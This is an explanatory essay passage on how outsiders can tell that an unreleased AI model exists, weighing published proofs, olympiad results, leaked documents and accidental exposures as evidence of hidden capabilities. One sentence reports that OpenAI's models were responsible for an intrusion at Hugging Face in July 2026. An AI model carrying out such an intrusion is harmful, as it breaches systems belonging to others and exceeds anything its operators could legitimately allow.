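Even if a company keeps all its staff quiet, a model's work can reveal that the model exists. In July 2025, an unreleased OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was found with an unreleased research version of Claude. Mills adds that an unreleased OpenAI model had helped produce hundreds of mathematical proofs.

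A proof is unusually good evidence of ability because anyone can check it without access to the model. It establishes a minimum level of ability but is much weaker evidence of what produced the result. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work, and developers use far more computing power in-house than customers do. Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford's rough estimate of "like 10,000x" more. A result no customer has matched could therefore come from more computing power or from a better model. Telling which would require giving a released model the same computing power and the same expert help.

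Such results also show only that a model existed by a certain day, not how much earlier the company had it. If outsiders had first seen o1's work in the eighth of its ten months in secret, they could have established a lead of only two months over its release. They would also have had to wait for the release to find that out, since the length of a lead is known only when a public model catches up. A published proof is a poor test of whether a public model has caught up, because later models can learn the proof in training. Researchers would need a new problem of similar difficulty, and nobody has a reliable way to measure difficulty.

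The olympiad result has a different weakness, which is that a model that barely earns a gold medal may score nearly the same as one that could do far harder mathematics. Google DeepMind also announced a gold-medal result within days, so OpenAI's model was ahead of what the public could use but not clearly ahead of Google DeepMind's. Neither result is strong evidence about ability in hacking or biology, where a hidden ability would matter more to a regulator.

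Leaked documents can date a model better, because they may name it and describe its tests. Documents that leaked in March 2026 revealed Mythos, which Anthropic had been using internally since 24 February and announced on 7 April. The leak came within five weeks of the model's first internal use, but at most about five weeks before the announcement. Accidents outside the company can also expose a model. The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 did so, although the public learned from OpenAI itself that its models were responsible.

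The most striking traces are ones that developers chose to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic gained prestige from their models' mathematical results, and no law restricts a model for being good at mathematics. They would have less reason to celebrate a new ability to design pathogens, so a lack of impressive results in that field is weak evidence that models lack the ability. A developer determined to hide a model could use it only to speed up its own research, and outsiders might see nothing until the company's next product was better than they expected.
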